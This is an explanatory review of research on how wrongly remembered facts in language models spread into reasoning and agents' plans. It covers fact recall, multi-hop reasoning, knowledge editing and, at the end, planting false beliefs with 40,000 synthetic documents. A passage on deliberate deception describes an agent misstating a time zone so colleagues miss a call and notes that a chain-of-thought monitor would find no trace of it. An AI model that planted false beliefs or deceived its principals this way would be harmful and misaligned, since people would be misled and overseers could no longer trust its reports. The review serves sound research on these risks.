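# Do Wrongly Remembered Facts Silently Spoil AI Reasoning and Agents' Plans?

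## What is a corrupted fact, and when is its damage silent?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a huge collection of documents by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, and slightly adjusting its *weights* after each mistake. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the model's simple processing units.

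A language model learns facts in training because they help it predict text. For example, it can better continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" if its weights encode the answer, Seattle. A trained model can therefore answer many questions without an encyclopedia or search engine. A *stored fact* is a claim that a model can produce from its weights alone. *Recall* is when the model produces that claim, whether it writes the claim out or only uses it internally. A *corrupted fact* is a stored fact that is false, whatever the cause.

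One wrong answer from a chatbot to a single question is a fairly small problem. The problem grows when the model uses that answer in a calculation, a plan or a booking. The false claim is then a *premise*, a claim that later steps rely on, and the user may see only the final result.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

Most leading language models are *transformers*, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. The model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Every layer adds two things to that list. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, works on the one token by itself:

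$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is a token's representation after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what attention adds and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP adds. The model computes its prediction from the last token's representation after the final layer.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where in this stack facts are stored. They ran GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights, on prompts such as the Space Needle one. Then they scrambled the numbers for "Space Needle" so that the model tended to lose the answer. In a third run they kept the scrambling but restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Over 1,000 factual statements, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token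 of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of that effect came from the MLPs. The team then treated one middle MLP as a lookup table and rewrote one entry, so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information as it moved, using GPT-2 and a 6-billion-weight model called GPT-J. They blocked attention between chosen words at chosen layers and watched how far the probability of the right answer fell. Recall came out as three steps:

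1. Early MLP layers *enrich* the subject. By the last token of "Kathmandu", say, the representation would carry many associated attributes, such as Nepal, the Himalayas and a time zone.
2. The words that state the relation ("UTC offset") pass their information to the last position in the prompt.
3. Attention in later layers *extracts* the one attribute that fits the relation.

Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. The extraction step appeared in about 70% of predictions, so the account leaves a fair amount unexplained even in these small models.

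Later work supports the same broad picture but finds more complicated details. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the smallest set of layers needed to retrieve a fact in two newer open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The subject's representation was ready early, after layer 4.6 of 32 on average in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. But building it usually took several layers, often with gaps between them, and for about four facts in five the team found a second, deeper route to the same answer. They call the popular view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". The location also depends on the architecture. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that factual associations in Qwen-based models lie more in attention than in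 MLPs.

Geva's and Hochman's teams both kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their findings describe successful recall. The best hint about incorrect recall is the Paris edit, after which the model gave a false answer through the same mechanism that had produced the true one.

### How a stored fact goes wrong

- **Too rare.** If the training text mentions a fact once or never, the weights may carry almost nothing of it and the model produces a plausible guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and grading keep this habit alive, because they reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty.
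- **Out of date.** Training ends on some date and the world carries on. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, point to software tools, whose interfaces change or disappear while a model's knowledge of them stays fixed in its weights.
- **False in the data.** Training text contains errors, and a model that gets good at predicting the text can get good at predicting those as well.
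- **Changed by later training or editing.** Developers usually train a model further after the first pass, and the choice of material affects its factual accuracy. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models fine-tuned on little-known facts tended to end up less accurate than models fine-tuned on well-known ones.
- **Planted on purpose.** Someone with access to the training data or the weights can insert a false fact deliberately, as the Paris edit did for research.

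Rarity is the cause with the best numbers behind it. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than fifty, and ran every reference through an automatic checker. They fitted the quality of recall with

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

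where $P$ is the number of weights, $S$ the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The other letters are fitted constants. Across the 16 models in the main fit, size and topic frequency alone explained 60% of the variation. Their explanation is crowding. A network has to pack in more facts than it has separate room for, so the representations overlap, and a fact comes out intact only if its own signal rises above the interference from the rest. More repetition in training strengthens the signal, and a bigger model lowers the interference. Smith and colleagues are careful to add that their data fit this account without ruling out others.

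Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model whose probabilities match its training data must invent some facts. The result covers arbitrary facts that can't be inferred from the rest of the data, typically those that appear only once. They found no such statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly, and they include references to publications among these. Models still get references wrong, so limited capacity or failed retrieval presumably causes some of these errors.

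Failed retrieval is common. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it given the original passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without writing out any reasoning. Recall was worst for rare facts. So a model can hold the right fact and still produce a wrong one, depending on how the question is asked.

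### A call at nine in Kathmandu

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Developers train *reasoning models* to write a long one, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Readers can check this text, but it may not faithfully record the computation behind the answer, as Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports.

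An *agent* is a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a calendar, and reading the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition that agents do this "with little to no human oversight". Lin and colleagues describe the work as a loop. The agent holds a belief state, which is its current picture of the situation. It uses the belief state and the goal to make a plan, turns the plan into a tool call, reads the result, updates the belief state and repeats. The *trajectory* is the full record of steps, tool calls and observations on one task. An *overseer*, a person or AI system that reviews the work and can stop or correct it, often has little evidence besides the trajectory.

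Suppose a manager asks an agent to invite colleagues to a call at 09:00 Kathmandu time, and the calendar tool takes times in UTC, the world's reference time. Nepal is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC, but the agent recalls the difference as 5 hours and 30 minutes.

| | Offset | Calculation | Time in UTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | UTC+5:45 | 09:00 − 5:45 | 03:15 |
| Booked | UTC+5:30 | 09:00 − 5:30 | 03:30 |

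The subtraction is correct, and nothing in the chain of thought marks the wrong offset as doubtful. The calendar accepts 03:30, which is a valid time, and returns a confirmation. The colleagues' calendars then convert the booking with the right offset and show 09:15, an ordinary time for a meeting. Unless somebody compares that with the original request, the call happens fifteen minutes late.

A model might give the wrong offset, UTC+5:30, because India and Sri Lanka use it, so it presumably appears far more often in writing about the region, and because Nepal itself used it until 1986. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work on "knowledge overshadowing", in which common facts suppress the recall of rarer related ones. The example is invented, and a leading model today would very probably get Kathmandu right, but it is useful because anyone can follow the arithmetic. The same sequence of events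 could start with an obscure program's default setting that far fewer documents record and far fewer readers would know.

### The four conditions

For the call to go wrong in this way, four things have to happen together.

1. **Wrong recall (W).** The agent produces 5:30 where the truth is 5:45.
2. **Use as a premise (U).** The booking depends on the offset. Yu and colleagues draw the same line: an error that a model mentions and then discards does not propagate. Had the calendar tool accepted local times, the wrong offset would have done nothing.
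3. **No repair (N).** The agent does not notice and fix the error before the invitations go out, for instance by looking up the time zone.
4. **No flag (S).** Nothing the agent writes marks the offset as uncertain. A note asking the manager to check it would leave the booking wrong, but the error would no longer be silent.

The probability of silent contamination is then a product:

$$P(\text{silent contamination}) = P(W)\cdot P(U \mid W)\cdot P(N \mid W,U)\cdot P(S \mid W,U,N)$$

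A bar means "given that". This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds exactly even if the four events are not independent. As a made-up example, if an agent wrongly recalls 5% of the facts it needs, relies on 80% of those, fails to repair 90% of the ones it relies on, and leaves 90% of the remainder unflagged, the result is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 3% of the facts. Halving any one factor halves the result.

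The condition after the bar in each probability matters a good deal when interpreting experiments. A model might hedge in a third of all its answers but hardly ever on the false ones it has already built on, and only the second rate belongs in the formula. Similarly, an experimenter who inserts an error into a model's text and waits for a correction measures how often the model corrects inserted errors. The model may correct its own errors more or less often.

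Later sections examine each factor, starting with how models use stored facts, true and false, then repair, and then wrong recall and flagging together. Agents need separate treatment because tools and notes give a false belief more chances both to be corrected and to spread.

### Failures that look similar

**Faulty logic from true premises.** An agent could recall 5:45 correctly, add where it should subtract, and book 14:45 UTC. Yu and colleagues discuss a real trace in which a model gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29 (it is 1) and carries the mistake into later products. Anyone can catch this error from the text alone by redoing the arithmetic, but that won't expose the wrongly recalled 5:30. When two members of Yu's laboratory independently annotated 48 full traces, they agreed least about which premises lacked support, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement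 and 0 is chance. They scored 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.86 for the reuse of errors. The sample was small, but the ordering makes sense because a reader often has to look outside the trace to check a premise.

Published work often uses one name for both kinds of error. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, define a reasoning failure as a marked departure from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. By that definition, the Kathmandu booking and a botched subtraction are both reasoning failures, although correcting the first requires a source and correcting the second requires rechecking the working.

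An agent can also go wrong by **misreading a document**, for example by miscopying the offset stated in the manager's email. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) uses the term "procedural hallucination" for failures to follow what the prompt itself specifies. In its example, a model counts the r's in "strawberry" correctly step by step but reports 6 or 8 once the working grows long. An overseer who has the prompt can find such an error by checking the output against it. Misreading can overlap with acting on a corrupted fact, because a stored fact can override the document. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes 2023 research on models that judged whether a conclusion followed by whether their training data had attested it, rather than by the premise they were given. If the email gives 5:45 and the agent uses 5:30 because that value is stored in its weights, it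 has both misread the email and acted on a corrupted fact.

**Deliberate deception.** An agent that wanted the colleagues to miss the start of the call could write the same sentence about UTC+5:30. For Yu and colleagues, a false answer counts as deception only if there is evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation. Repeating the answer or contradicting it elsewhere is not enough. Investigators have to change the incentives, or test what information the model has access to, and see whether the behaviour shifts. A correct answer about Kathmandu's offset in a fresh conversation does not prove that the model knew better, because Calderon and colleagues' results show that honest recall also varies with the phrasing of the question. The distinction also matters for oversight, because a monitor that scans chains of thought for signs of bad intent would find none in the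 Kathmandu trajectory.

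## How do models combine stored facts, with and without writing the steps down?

The Kathmandu booking rested on a single stored fact and a subtraction. Many tasks need several stored facts in a row, with the answer to one becoming the subject of the next. Each fact in such a chain is a *hop*, and a *two-hop question* needs two of them. "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a standard example:

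1. The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon.
2. The spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono.

Lennon is the *bridge entity*. The question doesn't name him, so a model has to identify him before it can look up his spouse. If the model wrongly recalled the performer as Paul McCartney, it would name the wrong person's wife even if it did the second lookup correctly.

A model can write the first step down before it takes the second, or it can answer straight away, which requires both lookups to happen inside the network. Models have long been much worse at answering straight away. In 2023 Press and colleagues named this shortfall the *compositionality gap*, which is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both facts. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), Press and colleagues found a substantial gap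 in several models.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined stored facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may have appeared together in the training text, so a model could answer correctly without ever finding the year. The team therefore dropped questions whose starting subject and answer might have appeared together in training. A model that relies on this shortcut could have the wrong birth year stored for Johansson and still name the right country.

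### Why the second lookup fails

A transformer runs through its layers in one direction, so it has to identify the bridge entity before it reaches the layers that hold the second fact. If it identifies Lennon in layer 20 but the fact about his spouse is stored in layer 10, it has already passed the layer where it could have used Lennon. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) is the usual reference for this kind of problem. According to a summary by Balesni and colleagues, the models in that study often identified the bridge entity, but later layers failed to use it.

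Timing can't be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, two of them would be in the right order about half the time, so two-hop accuracy should be around 50%. It should be higher if networks store facts more than once, and Hochman and colleagues found a second, deeper route for about four facts in five.

Balesni and colleagues tested whether models can combine stored facts, using invented ones to rule out shortcuts from earlier training. They made up facts about 693 sets of characters and cities, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them. For 450 of the sets, the training material also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") so that the models could learn the pattern. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts, each in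 30 phrasings. They then recalled those facts almost perfectly and mostly answered the new two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the steps, but scored no better than chance when they couldn't.

The team then forced the facts into the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones. Accuracy without writing the steps down stayed at about chance. Extra training that pushed the model to represent the bridge entity at layer 10 didn't help either, because the effect didn't carry over to new bridge entities.

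They guessed that a network represents "Hay" one way when Hay is the answer, but needs a different representation to look up a fact about Hay. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found something very similar in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on symbolic facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop examples. After training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in such examples, but accuracy stayed near chance, however long the training went on, if that fact had only appeared alone.

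The cause was a mismatch between the lower and upper layers. In training on single facts, such as who Lennon's spouse is, the lower layers already arrive at Ono, and the upper layers only turn that representation into an output word. In a two-hop question, the model has identified the bridge entity, Lennon, by layer 5, but the upper layers must then look up his spouse, a fact they have not learned to retrieve. Zhang and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear map from layer 5 to the final layer. The map reproduced the upper layers' work almost perfectly on single facts, but did clearly worse on two-hop questions.

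This diagnosis suggests a fix: *loop* the network. The output of the first pass is fed back through the same weights, so the layers that can look up facts run again. Looping substantially improved results on the cases that had failed. But the model was tiny, and it is not settled that large models work through hops in such a tidy order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) mainly examines that assumption.

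### Combining facts without writing

Balesni and colleagues found three situations in which models could combine facts unwritten:

- The two facts appeared in the same training document.
- The two facts appeared together in the prompt.
- One fact was invented and the other was ordinary knowledge from the original training.

The last of these is the most relevant to planted false facts. The team taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the ordinary ones about 65% of the time, so combining them perfectly would have given about 65% correct answers to the two-hop questions. It got roughly 20% right, which is a bit under a third of that but still well above chance. This means that a single false fact added by later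 training can connect to true facts the model already had.

Training on more than a trillion tokens of ordinary text can leave models poor at combining two facts, even when both are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on one to two trillion tokens of text derived from the web. One test supplied all the facts in the prompt, so the models didn't need to recall any from their weights. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, linked three more people to them with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked when someone in the second group was born. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. The 8-billion-weight transformers reached about 50%, and every other model stayed within five points of guessing. When 500 tokens of unrelated text were mixed in, those transformers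 lost most of their advantage. All of the models could retrieve a directly stated year almost perfectly from a short prompt, so the difficulty came from the extra step of linking one person to another.

These were base models, without the later training that commercial models get, and Llama 3.1 8B had about fifteen times as much training text. Larger models with more training do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models immediately answer questions that join unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of two-hop questions right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of three-hop questions right. No model did much better than chance with four hops. When Claude Opus 4.5 could write out its reasoning,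 it scored 96.8% across the whole set.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were raised somewhat by *filler*. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. These numbers carry no information but give the network more positions to compute at. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Users also have no official way to switch off Gemini's reasoning, and Greenblatt put the chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated its score at a bit under 10%.

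By September 2026 the limit had moved again. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, on 24 hand-written prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. Four of the prompts started from a city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model had to count the letters in that inventor's surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. These four differed only in how they identified the city.

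| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. These numbers are rough because they come from 24 prompts that were not chosen to be representative. But the questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers, and the API reported no reasoning tokens.

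It is unclear why Astra is so much better. Subramani leans towards a looped architecture as the explanation, which would fit what Zhang and colleagues saw in their small model, but also reports that OpenAI credits Astra's greater intelligence. Raschka, in a newsletter on machine learning, treats the reports about Astra's architecture as rumours and questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning.

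### What a reader of the reasoning can see

Suppose the manager asks for a call at 09:00 "at the client's head office". The agent has to recall that the client is based in Kathmandu and then recall Kathmandu's UTC offset. If it can only combine the two facts by writing the steps down, its chain of thought will usually contain a line such as "Kathmandu is UTC+5:30". An overseer can look up that claim, although nothing in the line signals doubt. If the agent combines the facts internally, the first thing the overseer sees is a booking at 03:30 UTC, and they have to work backwards to find which facts produced it.

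The compositionality gap used to offer some protection, but the 2026 results remove much of it for short chains. Getting from the client to the city to the time zone takes two hops. Both are probably easier than the hops in Greenblatt's questions, which deliberately combine unrelated facts, because related facts tend to appear in the same documents. A leading model could plausibly make both hops without writing them down. Long chains of obscure facts still seem to need written steps.

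These experiments measure what models can do when they aren't allowed to write, but reasoning models normally write a lot. Even when a model writes, its text may not contain the premises it used. In the filler experiments, Gemini 3 Pro did better on hidden lookups when the only visible text was a row of numbers.

A model that fails to combine its stored facts can still give a wrong answer. If it can't get from Russ to Hay to Showing, it still names a city, usually the wrong one. Correcting the stored facts would not fix this error, because the cause is the failure to combine them.

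### How much an inherited error adds

When a model does write its steps down, or gets the sub-questions one at a time, each answer becomes a premise for the next. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, built a test that shows how much damage this does. It has 967 four-hop questions, which human annotators checked and split into single steps with known answers. One of them asks which political party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968:

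1. The author of *Candida* is Bernard Shaw.
2. Shaw's country of citizenship is Ireland.
3. The number of years equals the number of three-person committees that seven candidates can form, which is 35.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 is Fine Gael.

On the full four-option questions, GPT-5.4 scored 49% when it answered directly and 71% with a chain of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55% and 73%, respectively.

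The team then asked each step separately, giving the model either the correct answers to all earlier steps or its own earlier answers. Under direct prompting, averaged across models, step 4, the last step, went wrong 28.3% of the time with correct earlier answers and 33.0% of the time with the model's own, a difference of only 4.7 points. Most of the errors at the last step therefore came from the difficulty of that step.

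An increase of 4.7 points looks small for error propagation, but it is an average over all questions, including the many where the model had made no earlier mistake to pass on. If $q$ is the share of questions with at least one earlier mistake, then

$$\text{added error} = q \times (e_{\text{own}} - e_{\text{correct}})$$

where $e_{\text{own}}$ and $e_{\text{correct}}$ are the step-4 error rates on those particular questions under the two conditions. The three models with published scores for each step got steps 1 to 3 wrong about 11–14% of the time. If those mistakes fell independently, about a third of the questions would have at least one, and an earlier mistake would raise the error rate at step 4 by about 14 points. If they all fell on the same questions, $q$ would be about 14% and the increase about 34 points. This is a back-of-envelope estimate, but either figure is far more serious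 than 4.7.

Both are also well short of certain failure, likely for a few reasons. Some mistakes don't change the answer. A model that credited *Candida* to Seán O'Casey, another Irish playwright, would still arrive at Ireland. With four options, a model can also pick the right one from a wrong premise by luck or by elimination. And a question hard enough to cause an early mistake may be one where step 4 would have failed anyway, so the early mistake makes no difference. The effect could well be larger for an agent that books a meeting or sets a parameter, because it has no list of four options to choose from.

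Writing out the reasoning lowered the error rate at every step, but the pattern of inherited errors remained. It helped most where the models already had the facts. A chain of thought added 21.9 points on questions where the models got all four single steps right, but nothing where they got three of the four wrong. Gu and colleagues call this a "knowledge floor".

### Writing also changes what a model recalls

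Reasoning affects which facts a model can retrieve as well as how it organises them, so the knowledge floor is a slightly less strict limit than it seems. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can run with reasoning on or off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B) on mostly one-hop questions, which can't be broken into steps. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and estimated the chance that a given number of samples would include at least one right answer. Reasoning raised that chance for every model on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. A model can therefore retrieve some facts it seems not to know after it has written for a while.

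Further experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed two mechanisms. The first is extra computation, much like that from Greenblatt's filler. When the team replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. On the first set, the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens.

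The other mechanism is *factual priming*, in which recalling related facts makes the needed one easier to retrieve. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The team then took the facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. Across the full question sets, supplying short lists of such facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

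But the model produces these helpful facts from its own weights, and some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each fact in its own reasoning traces separately, this time with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, traces with only correct facts led to a correct final answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, where the questions follow simple templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

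Much of that difference arises because hard questions make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, so the team compared traces for the same question. The gap shrank but remained. A line fitted to the two success rates had a slope of 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other, where 1 would mean no difference. This comparison still doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since generally poor recall during an attempt could produce both. Experiments that insert a chosen error into written reasoning are better suited to testing whether false facts cause wrong answers.

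The practical gain from avoiding false facts was also fairly small. Keeping only traces that stated some facts raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and requiring all of those facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. Many false statements in a chain of thought evidently do no harm, because the model never relies on them. This makes sense for one-hop questions, where the related facts only help the model recall the answer. In a chain like Shaw, Ireland and Fine Gael, the later steps depend much more on the earlier ones.

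## Does a false fact in the weights change the conclusions that depend on it?

A model that has one fact about a topic wrong probably has others wrong too, so it is hard to trace a bad conclusion to a single error. *Knowledge editing* avoids this problem. Researchers choose a fact that a model has right, change it inside the trained model, and look for the consequences. They know which false value they put in and can compare the edited model with the original.

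Researchers usually write an edit as

$$(s, r, o \rightarrow o')$$

where $s$ is a subject, $r$ a relation, $o$ the old object and $o'$ the new one. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, use an American baseball player as their example: (Eddie Mathews, citizenship, United States → United Kingdom). If the model treated this like any other fact, the change would have *ripple effects*. The capital of Mathews's country would go from Washington to London and its currency from the dollar to the pound, while the capital of the United States would stay where it is.

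*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out four standard measures of an edit. *Reliability* is whether the model answers the original question with the new object, and *generalisation* is whether it still does when the question is reworded. *Locality* is whether unrelated answers stay the same. *Portability* is whether the model uses the new object in further reasoning, so it is the closest measure of U, the use of a wrong fact as a premise.

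### Narrow edits mostly fail to spread

RippleEdits (Cohen and colleagues, 2023) replaced facts about popular subjects with false ones and tested whether the model's answers reflected the simple logical implications. MQuAKE (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used questions that linked two to four facts, including edited ones. In both of these early benchmarks, editing a fact did not reliably change the answers that depended on it. A model could state the new fact when asked directly but fail to use it in a question that relied on it.

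Yao and colleagues ran MQuAKE on newer models, using editing methods that included ROME, which was also used to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. On one version of the benchmark, Llama 3 8B got 86% of the single steps right after ROME edits but only 16% of the multi-hop questions. With MEMIT, a successor that makes many edits at once, it got 74% and 10%. Some of this gap comes from the usual trouble models have combining facts without writing out the steps, since the unedited model got only 29% of the multi-hop questions right (presumably scored against the original answers). But the edited models did clearly worse than the unedited one.

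A false fact edited into a model can spoil a conclusion even if the model never reasons correctly from it. When asked for the capital of Mathews's country, the MEMIT-edited model answered Moscow, and a model edited with AlphaEdit, a more recent method of the same type, answered Birmingham.

Why do the edits get lost? Most methods change only one or a few layers. Yao and colleagues describe the output of an edited MLP as

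$$\text{output}(x) = Wx + G(x)\,\delta(x)$$

where $Wx$ is what the layer produced before, $\delta(x)$ is what the edit adds, and $G(x)$ is a switch. The switch is 1 when the input looks like the edited subject and 0 otherwise. This protects unrelated facts, but it also means that the edit does nothing unless the subject shows up in the layer that contains it.

Edits therefore have the same ordering problem as two-hop questions in general. Suppose someone edits the capital of the United States and then asks about the capital of Mathews's country. By the time the model arrives at "United States", it has passed the early layers that ROME edits, so it retrieves the old capital. WISE, a method that edits late layers, has the reverse problem. If someone uses it to change Mathews's citizenship, the model retrieves the old citizenship before it reaches the edit. Consistent with this account, ROME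 did worse in the experiments when the edited fact was the second hop, and WISE did worse when it was the first.

To fix this, the team trained all layers on small puzzles that need the new fact in different places. For a person whose new citizenship is Japanese, one puzzle is to find the page that mentions the person's country in a book that mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72. This training raised Llama 3 8B's multi-hop score to 57%.

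MQuAKE's counterfactual edits are often absurd, because they swap in a random new object. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, built a more realistic set called FictBio, with changes such as a new chief executive or head of government. The new office-holders were invented people, so the model had no earlier knowledge of them. These are the results for Qwen3-32B when it answered without written reasoning:

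| Method | Reworded question about the new fact | Multi-hop question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 38% | 3% |
| MEMIT | 62% | 4% |
| AlphaEdit | 63% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning on reworded questions and answers | 100% | 87% |
| Training on background stories and multi-hop questions | 99% | 94% |

The first three methods scored 90–97% on the original wording, so an edit can look nearly perfect on the exact question it targets. They still did poorly when the changes were realistic. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts did far better, although its score fell to 37% on questions that needed two or three of the new facts at once.

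#### Reasoning models that return to the old fact

A model that thinks at length has more chances to recall what it knew before the edit. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, observed this in reasoning models that take images and text. One model was given a photo of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, and an edit that called the institution Brasenose College, Oxford. In its chain of thought, the model recognised the building, rejected the edit and gave the old answer.

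With the edited facts supplied in the prompt, a reasoning model called Vision-R1 gave the new answer and based it on the edit in 57.2% of cases where the photo was compatible with the edit, and in 10.8% of cases where the photo contradicted it. A common test missed this problem because it feeds the model the target answer piece by piece and checks whether it predicts the next piece, without letting it reason first. Scores on that test come out near 100%.

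This is fairly weak evidence about false facts in the weights. In the clearest cases, the false fact was in the prompt, and the model was also given a photo that contradicted it. A text-only model that has misremembered a time zone has no comparable evidence to check against. When the team changed Vision-R1's weights by fine-tuning, the model stopped producing properly formatted reasoning altogether.

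#### Damage from the edit itself

That kind of collapse is a problem for the whole method, because a wrong answer after an edit may only mean that the edit damaged the model. Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of the damage. A model's internal representations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts them by $c_k$ in direction $k$, the size of the shift relative to the normal signal is

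$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of sample inputs and $\sigma_k$ reflects how much the representations normally vary in that direction. In the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that the team lists, the largest $\sigma$ was at least four million times the smallest. Even a small edit can therefore swamp the normal signal in the weak directions.

However, damage probably isn't the main reason edits fail to spread. In Yao and colleagues' tests, MEMIT left Qwen2.5 7B's score on school maths problems almost unchanged, at 82%, but the edited model still answered fewer than 10% of the multi-hop questions correctly on the same version of MQuAKE.

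### Planting a fact with 40,000 documents

*Synthetic document finetuning* plants a belief by training the model further on many machine-written documents that present the belief as true. Safety researchers use it to set up test scenarios, and an attacker with access to the weights could too. This method gives nearly the opposite result from narrow editing.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison in *Believe It or Not*. For each false fact, they had a language model describe a world in which the fact is true, including the background, supporting reasons and some implications. Another model turned this description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, at a cost of roughly $80 per fact. They then fine-tuned the target model on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Including the web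 pages made the model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts fell into four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights |
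| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For comparison, they tried to instil the same facts with the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts, and with AlphaEdit, for which they split each description into single-sentence claims.

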